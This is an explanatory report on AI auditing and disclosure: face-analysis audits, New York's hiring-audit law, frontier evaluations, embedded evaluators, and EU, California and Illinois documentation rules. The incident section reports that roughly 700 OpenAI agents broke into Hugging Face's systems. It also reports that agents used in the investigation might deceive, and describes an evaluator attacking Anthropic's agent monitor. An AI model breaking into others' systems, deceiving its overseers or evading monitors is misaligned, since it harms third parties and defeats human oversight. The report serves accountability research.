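*Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and named all three companies in the published results. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined what the companies did next. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products on the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

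All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The table shows the change in their error rates, in percentage points, and the error rates of the other two companies.

| | All faces | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft and Megvii: fall in error since the first audit | 5.72 to 8.3 points | 17.7 to 30.4 points |
| Amazon: error in August 2018 | 8.66% | 31.37% |
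| Kairos: error in August 2018 | 6.60% | 22.50% |

The named companies improved most for darker-skinned women, the group their programs had served worst. They also narrowed the accuracy gaps between men and women and between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. Amazon's program misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women, an error rate about as bad as the worst in the first audit.

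The timing and pattern suggest that the audit had an effect. Amazon and Kairos could have read about Gender Shades, yet their products still had large errors months later. Companies may therefore respond more to being named in an audit than to learning that their industry has a problem.

But nobody tested Amazon's and Kairos's products during the first audit, so the comparison can't show how much those products changed. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% then, it would have fallen by almost 19 points without any publicity, slightly more than the smallest fall among the named companies. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't choose the three companies at random, and five companies are too few to rule out other explanations, such as that the named companies were already planning new versions. The named companies knew which kinds of faces the auditors would check, so the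 results don't prove that the programs improved equally on other photographs.

Gender Shades was in some ways an easy case, because the fault was simple to measure and a company could fix it without giving up a profitable product. The repeated audits of Facebook's advertisements had less effect, perhaps because the company had more to lose from changing its targeting. Raji and Buolamwini (2023) returned to their study in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* and wrote that researchers still struggled to understand the real-world effects of audits.

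### New York's hiring law

New York City tried making audits compulsory with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the software.

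The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. That is below the four-fifths threshold that American employment regulators use, but the city's law sets no minimum. The employer can publish the ratio and keep using the software, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

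*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) studied how employers responded in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law's requirements.

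Wright and colleagues explain why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach, even though these numbers look like widespread lawbreaking. The employer might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. It might also have sent its notices by email or regular mail, or put the documents where hardly anyone would find them. Some of these cases would break the law and others wouldn't, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance".

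Much of the uncertainty comes from the city's definition of the software. An employer falls under the law if it relies only on the software's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore buy the same program and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

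Another employer replied that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York, in order to comply. The law changed how that company hired in one city but did not make the software any fairer for applicants in the others.

The published audits looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the programs on the market, perhaps most, fell short of that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but pointed out that doing so could make financial sense. The theoretical maximum fine for not complying was $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

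Employers also left 20% of the impact ratios out of their reports, because the city's rules let them omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups. The rule lets employers avoid publishing unreliable numbers, but it leaves people in the smallest groups with the least information about how the software treats them.

Most employers rent the software from another company, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the model or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city left auditors to work out how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

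The students' search was also limited because its sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and software for hiring warehouse workers or shop assistants may be different. The law was also only a few months old. But later evidence suggests that weak enforcement was part of the problem. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city had identified one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same group. The city has promised to look for breaches more actively.

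### Do frontier developers act on evaluations?

No law like New York's applied to frontier models in these years, so any effect depended mostly on developers' willingness to respond. On November 18, 2026, the Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study in which Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of such responses. Casper had also led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box access.

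Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings. The researchers picked out 211 that were unfavourable, concerned a particular model or developer, and described a possible danger by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk.

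They counted a response only if the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate measure and credited the finding. Suppose an evaluator shows that a model will help people write attack software. A new filter would count if the company announced it and said that the evaluator's report prompted it. The same filter wouldn't count if the company never mentioned the evaluator, and neither would a statement that the company takes security seriously.

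By this test, 154 of the 179 findings (86%) had no adequate public response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of outside findings that developers didn't publicly connect to a repair, so they may have fixed some of those problems without saying so. They may have good reasons not to describe a new protection against weapons research, for example. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The study also covers only published reports, so it could miss private warnings that led to repairs before release, as some from the British and American government institutes did.

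When a company credits outside evaluators with a fix, that is also imperfect evidence of their influence, since the company may already have known about the problem. But developers are largely responsible for this uncertainty, because they could publish what they did about each finding. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes could make developers more consistent.

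### An investigation after harm

After AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate from its offices for six days. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators had far more access than ordinary evaluators. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. OpenAI originally invited them for two days, but brought them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. The extra data helped them establish that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack.

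They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request it. There was too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents in the attack. METR warned that the agents doing the analysis often made mistakes, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception.

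METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic scope and terms of the inquiry. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings.

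The agreed scope matters most for judging what the inquiry could change. METR examined what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. Shortly before the investigation began, METR had called for inquiries to trace such behaviour back to a model's training and test the developer's proposed remedies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thought such inquiries could take weeks or months.

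OpenAI drew partly on METR's work in its own report on the incident. The company's most visible response, a two-week pause in some of its training, was already public on August 18, eight days before METR's report appeared. The investigators had by then shared drafts with OpenAI, so their work may have contributed, but the incident alone would have given the company plenty of reason to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

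### Evaluators inside the company

The incident increased interest in "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The trial revealed several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. A company can act on such findings before anyone suffers harm, which was impossible in the Hugging Face case.

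On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who would see roughly what its own risk teams see and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access.

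Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes critics who disagreed with parts of this plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thought any right to redact would defeat the purpose. He also worried that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with staff would struggle to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Their worry about friendship is plausible, but it applies to anyone who spends long enough in a company to understand it, and Chiodo himself says that auditors primarily need access to people.

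The first partnership raised a more ordinary conflict of interest. In mid-September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. The two companies' press releases didn't address this, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Outside evaluators also need enough time for their findings to influence a release. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the public release. SecureBio says it got four, and it cut back its tests to fit. A voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 business days are often necessary.

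Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, propose giving evaluators continuous access and having them publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would then publish a reply saying which recommendations it will adopt and how, and report on its progress. If it left a serious concern unresolved, the evaluators could take the matter to the developer's board. Such replies would supply much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues couldn't find. Neither Amodei's nor Altman's commitment, as Charnock and colleagues describe them, includes a duty to reply.

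### Would the new rules avoid New York's problems?

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and NVIDIA signed a White House accord that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a frontier developer can decline to sign, whereas New York's employers had to argue that the law didn't cover them. A signatory that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under the accord.

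Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers will have to pay for an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York State's frontier AI law requires this. The next table compares the Illinois law and Anthropic's pledge with the weaknesses in New York City's law.

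| Weakness in New York City | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Employers can decide that the law doesn't apply | Repeated, since the arrangement is voluntary | Mostly avoided, since it covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Auditors often can't examine the software | Avoided, if evaluators get the promised access | Avoided, since developers must provide all materials reasonably necessary |
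| Employers can keep bad results private | Partly avoided, since evaluators can publish but Anthropic can redact | Partly avoided, since the law sets rules for publishing the report |
| A bad result doesn't oblige anyone to fix the software | Repeated | Largely repeated, since the auditor checks compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks |
| Weak enforcement | Repeated, since no authority can penalise the company | Depends on the state's Attorney General |

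The revenue threshold may be the most useful change. Outsiders should usually be able to work out which companies owe an audit, so a missing report would suggest that a company had not complied. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, auditors must also get unredacted versions of material the developer has published in redacted form. This would help them judge whether the company had removed trade secrets or embarrassing facts.

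The law is weaker on what an auditor should do when a safety framework's requirements are too lax. Because developers write their own frameworks, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its framework even though the framework left a serious danger uncontrolled. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike financial auditors, who have had such standards for decades, AI auditors are still arguing about theirs.

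Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher figure is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers. A penalty may still matter to a developer that wants to avoid a public finding against it, but New York's experience suggests that a company will compare the penalty with what it would lose by revealing a problem.

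California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. A public register could help a company or regulator avoid a careless auditor. New York City had nothing similar, not even a central collection of audit reports. But registering auditors doesn't require a company to publish a bad result or act on it.

Congress may change these arrangements before the first Illinois audits begin. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced on July 23, 2026, which would require independent audits and set a uniform national standard. Depending on its final wording, the law could extend mandatory audits to developers nationwide or replace the Illinois rules with weaker ones.

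## Who are the documents written for now?

People other than auditors also read a developer's documents. Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card for seven kinds of reader, including people affected by a model. In 2026, a developer may describe the same model in a system card, a risk report and several legal filings. The fullest of these go to company leaders and regulators, and sometimes to outside evaluators. Customers and the public get less detail, and the public can rarely do much about what it reads.

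### One passage from a system card

A system card has to make sense to regulators, software developers, researchers, journalists and future users, as Samadi observed in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026). These readers have different decisions to make, so a passage that helps one may be useless to another.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is a good example. OpenAI tried to get its image model to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biotoxins or other dangerous substances. It then asked a bioweapons expert to check the pictures, and the expert thought that in limited cases they were accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore set its mitigations "as if this model were high capability in biology". It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had another model check all inputs and outputs against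 it.

The passage supports a decision about which safeguards the product needed. OpenAI's leaders can see why they should pay for an extra filter, and a regulator can see that the company took the stricter option without first proving it was necessary. An outsider who wanted to dispute the decision would need more information, because OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it tried or how many pictures worried the expert. It tested the new filter on 772 images but reports only that the results were comparable to those of its text filters.

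OpenAI gives more numbers for its safeguards as a whole. It had the standard version of the model generate 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The filters would have caught 658 of those and missed 27, or 3.9%. An evaluator judging the filters would look at that miss rate. OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the results were safe, counting both the 2,427 harmless images and the 658 the filters would have blocked. That figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to launch the product.

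Other documents have fewer readers. OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report for the company's Safety Advisory Group, and METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. These readers can ask the company for further tests, which a member of the public reading a system card usually can't.

### Contesting a use and accepting a risk

Suppose a council uses a language model to summarise applications for social housing. An applicant who writes English as a second language suspects that the model left out her medical condition. To challenge the council, she needs to know that it used the model, whether the developer advised against this use, and how often the model makes such mistakes with writing like hers. Someone must also be obliged to answer her. A document serves public accountability if it helps her or her advocate contest the council's use of the model.

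In a risk assurance document, the developer states a risk, such as a novice making a biotoxin with the model's help, and argues that it is low enough to accept. The reader has to be able to judge whether the argument is sound. Some of the evidence may be confidential, because showing how well a filter works may require describing the prompts that got past it.

If a competent regulator has read the full report, the developer can black out half of the public copy without making the regulator's judgement any worse. But the housing applicant, who sees only the public copy, can't use anything the developer has blacked out.

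One document can serve both purposes. A regulator can represent the public, so even a confidential report may contribute to accountability if the regulator is able and willing to demand changes. If a developer publishes its argument about a risk, outsiders can at least look for mistakes in it.

The fullest kind of assurance document is a safety case. The developer makes a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, breaks it down into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For the image model, the main claim might be that releasing it would not meaningfully help novices make biotoxins. The developer could support this with three smaller claims:

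- The filter blocks nearly all dangerous pictures, according to tests on known examples.
- Users can't easily get around the filter, according to red teamers who tried.
- The company would notice people who kept trying and suspend their accounts, according to its monitoring records.

If red teamers later found an easy way around the filter, a reader could see which part of the argument had failed. A reader might also notice a missing claim, such as that thieves can't copy the model and run it without the filter.

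Samadi argues that readers have to treat system cards as safety cases, even though companies rarely call them that, because each card supports a decision to release a model. Samadi compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and thought the best ones let an outsider follow the reasoning from test results to safeguards to the remaining risk. Meta, for instance, reported that its model Muse Spark was probably high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and explained why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for weapons, so it applied the stricter protections. This is one person's reading of a small set of documents, but it shows that a public card can contain an argument as well as scores.

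### What the law requires, and who sees it

In Europe and California, the law now requires separate documents for separate readers.

| Document | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Businesses that build on the model; regulators on request | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to publish it |
| EU Safety and Security Model Report | The European AI Office | A summary, if people need it to assess or reduce systemic risks |
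| EU summary of training content | Everyone | All of it |
| California safety framework and transparency report | Everyone | Both, on the developer's website |
| California summary of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The summary is confidential |

The form and the Model Report come from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the whole code. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't listed as a signatory.

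Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, a developer should give its business customers their part of the form without waiting for a request. The AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the Commission, must request its part, explain why it needs the information and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National regulators must request information through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must respect its confidentiality. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of it.

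The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has a box beside each item to show who should see it. The AI Office can get the model's size to two significant figures, while customers get only a range. Customers learn in broad terms where the training data came from and how the developer processed it, but only the authorities can see the developer's description of how it dealt with biases in the data. A company building a tool to rank job applicants would seem to need that description at least as much as a regulator. The company can ask the developer for anything else it needs to understand the model's limits, and should normally get an answer within 14 days.

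The Model Report is much closer to a safety case. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the developer to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

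The developer also has to include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This improves on the GPT-4 system card, for which OpenAI picked examples by hand, because random examples let the AI Office compare the developer's conclusions with typical results. The Office can also ask for more examples later.

A developer should give the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith may send the report up to 15 business days late if it first supplies an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

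The public summary can be much less detailed, and the developer may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary at all if the model is about as safe as an approved reference model, or safer.

The EU's summary of training content is entirely public and serves a different group of readers. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* includes copyright among the legitimate interests that the summary should serve. Developers can list the main collections of data they used and describe other sources in general terms. A novelist might learn from the summary that a developer had used a particular archive of books, and then consult a lawyer. Of the EU's three documents, it comes closest to public accountability. Developers have had to publish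 it for new models since August 2, 2025, and have until August 2, 2027 for older ones, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They must publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially changed model. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the report mainly covers the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, third-party evaluations and the steps taken to reduce risk.

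Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are usually due every three months, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes them as confidential.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the thinking behind the law. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers may regulate the wrong thing if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check it. The intended readers include future lawmakers, who can use the evidence to write better rules.

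Ordinary readers have less power. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to comply, and can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Employees can still sue if the company punishes them for reporting a danger. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required third-party audits. SB 53 left the audits out, although its sponsor thinks they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

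New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must register starting in November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Like the California and Illinois laws, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government could still override such laws, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI.

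### Do these documents descend from model cards?

The next table compares the original model card with three of the newer documents. The California column is based on Latham & Watkins' summary of the law.

| | Model card | EU form | EU Model Report | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Intended uses and uses to avoid | Intended or prohibited uses | Past and expected uses | Intended uses |
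| Training data | Where possible | In some detail | In outline | Not in the summary |
| Test results | Broken down by group | None | All that bear on systemic risks | Results of risk assessments |
| Outside evaluation | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | None | None | Yes | Not in the summary |

The EU form has the most in common with the ethics researchers' formats. It covers intended uses, as a model card does, and its questions about how the developer obtained, labelled and cleaned the data overlap with those in a datasheet. But technical documents for many products describe what the product is for and what it is made from. The form has no section for test results, so it leaves out the model card's most distinctive feature, results for different groups.

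No citation settles the question either. In the Transparency Chapter, the European Commission gives the AI Act and two of its annexes as the basis for the form, and doesn't mention model cards or datasheets. This is weak evidence against a connection, since rules seldom cite academic papers.

The people who wrote the chapter may have known the earlier work. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Nuria Oliver as the chapter's chair and Rishi Bommasani as its vice-chair. Bommasani also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, which acknowledges earlier research on algorithmic auditing. He therefore probably knew about model cards, but this doesn't show that he used them for the form.

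The Model Report comes more obviously from the companies' own safety practices. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, treats the Code's safety frameworks as another name for existing company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that are relevant to each safety measure in a draft of the Code.

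The Model Report may still derive indirectly from the model card, because OpenAI credited the model card as an inspiration for its GPT-4 system card. However, the parts of the Model Report that most resemble company documents, such as the tests for severe risks and the reasons for release, are those that companies added to the model card later.

SB 53 came from a state working group that the governor set up after vetoing the earlier bill. A California Assembly committee described the law as a very light-touch approach that uses transparency to ensure safety and accountability. The transparency report it requires covers much of what developers already put in their system cards. Its requirements for safety frameworks are close to the EU's, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both.

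### Should the public see more?

Critics object that a company chooses the evidence in its own card and that readers can't check what it left out. Samadi points out that the most important evidence for a release decision often stays inside the company. *AI Transparency Atlas* argues that many system cards are too general to act on and that users have no practical way to tell whether they are complete or accurate. Particular facts can also be hard to find. *AI Transparency Atlas* counted 947 different section names in AI documentation, including 97 for information about how to use a model.

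Some supporters of confidential auditing share these concerns. Brundage and colleagues accept that outsiders often can't tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result, and that the people most affected by AI systems can do little to contest what happens to them. The housing applicant might find the developer's intended uses in a system card, but none of the documents in the first table has to state how often the model misreads writing like hers or that the council used it.

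The case for confidentiality is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI had published the infographics that worried its expert, it would have given them to the people it was trying to stop. Most readers also couldn't have judged whether the instructions would work. A regulator with the right specialists could examine the infographics privately, repeat the test and ask about cases the company had left out. Brundage and colleagues compare this kind of review to financial auditing.

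That arrangement depends on the regulator having enough specialists with time to question the unredacted reports. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the chairs of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. In a statement published with the chapter, they praised the existing staff but said that urgent deadlines left nobody with the job of following developments at the frontier.

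Preventing misuse also justifies only some of what developers keep private. The EU lets them withhold commercial secrets as well as details that would weaken their safeguards if published, and much of the information on the Model Documentation Form would be more useful to a competitor than to someone building a weapon. A developer could publish how accurately its model summarises housing applications written in different kinds of English without helping anyone make a biotoxin.

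## Do the documents still cover discrimination, data and labour?

Developers of leading AI models still publish some tests for bias, but most disclose very little about their training data, the people who prepare it or the energy that training uses. Gebru and colleagues designed their datasheet to record how much crowdworkers earned and whether people had consented to the use of their data, and Mitchell and colleagues designed their model card to report results by group. Researchers have since found that developers report almost nothing about labour and far less than they used to about the environment. The evidence on how much they report about discrimination is more mixed.

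### The Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, usually general-purpose model that other people build products on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a way to score how much the developers of these models disclose. It uses 100 indicators drawn from earlier research and public debate, each worth one point. "Upstream" indicators cover the data, labour and computing that go into a model, "model" indicators cover the model itself, and "downstream" indicators cover its distribution and use.

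*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then dispute their draft scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
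| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies for themselves, the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Companies did worst on upstream indicators in both later editions. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they earned 46% of the upstream points, 61% of the model points and 65% of the downstream points. The 2025 averages work out at 27%, 46% and 49%.

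In 2025, companies earned only 15% of the points for describing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They earned 26% for computing, which includes energy and water, and 31% for explaining how they acquired their data. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed data from. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models. Meta was an exception. It estimated that training Llama 4 emitted the equivalent of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide.

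The Index is less useful on discrimination. The first two editions had separate questions about unintended harms, such as bias. In 2025 Wan and colleagues merged those questions into a broader group on risks, and none of the new indicators is specifically about bias or results by group. A high score therefore doesn't show that a company tested its model for bias or compared its results across groups.

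### One point in OpenAI's report

The tenth indicator in the 2025 edition covers the people who write or label training data. For each of its five largest sources of new human-made data, a company has to report the workers' pay, any country where at least a quarter of them are located, and their labour protections. It can also earn the point by disclosing that it doesn't know.

The researchers provide an invented sample answer. In it, one team works in the United States for $20 an hour on data that needs no special protections. An outside contractor pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month and protects them when they handle toxic content.

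The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the Index, gives OpenAI's o3 model a zero on this indicator, with the entry "Not disclosed". OpenAI's system card says that some training data came from "human trainers and researchers", but not where these people live or what they earned.

A developer can disclose some information and still get a zero, for example if it gives its workers' pay and location but leaves out their protections. OpenAI said that it filters personal information out of its training data, but it earned no point for explaining the purpose of its data processing because it said so little about the rest. It did earn a point for naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages from the internet, and explaining how website owners can block it.

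### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency got worse between 2024 and 2025. They may be right, but the change in average score is weak evidence because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Some of the others became stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, such as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

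Suppose a company disclosed the same facts in both years and scored 58 in 2024. If 17 of its answers no longer met the stricter standard and it earned no points on the new questions, it would score 41 without being any more secretive. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them, so the net effect is hard to work out.

The set of companies assessed also changed. The 2025 edition included Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, and only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the others, possibly because they were more open to begin with, or because they knew where to find the information and could publish more during the process.

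Better evidence comes from companies that stopped answering a question they had answered before. In 2024, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it used to train its model and how much carbon the training emitted. It disclosed none of these in 2025, although its overall score was among the three highest. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Both companies submitted reports in both years, so a change in which companies took part can't explain these declines, but the new questions might partly explain them.

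### What developers and outsiders test

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) covered discrimination more directly. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly studies and leaderboards by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each of seven subjects, including bias, environmental cost and the work of labelling data and moderating content. A 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. The criteria for costs were slightly different.

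Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64, but this gap mainly reflects how often developers leave a subject out, and it exaggerates the difference in quality. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each subject, so a study that ignored bias would hardly affect the outsiders' average for bias. Developers, however, got a zero for every subject they left out. If two developers published excellent bias tests and eight published none, the developers' average for bias would be only 0.6, even though the two tests might be as good as any outsider's.

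The trend over time is more informative, so the next table gives yearly averages for developers' release reports, calculated from the study's quarterly figures and weighted by the number of models.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
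| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Environmental cost | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Reporting on environmental impact fell the most, from well above a vague mention to almost nothing. Reporting on labour started low and nearly disappeared. Only 15 of all 186 release reports (about 8%) mentioned it.

The decline is less certain for bias. The average rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023, though that quarter included only 11 models. Reporting on unequal performance between groups, the measure closest to Mitchell and colleagues' disaggregated evaluation, fell after 2022 and then showed no steady trend.

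The mix of developers also changed from year to year, so Reuel and colleagues compared successive models from the same company. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early language models, OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. This makes it less likely that new and less careful developers account for the whole trend.

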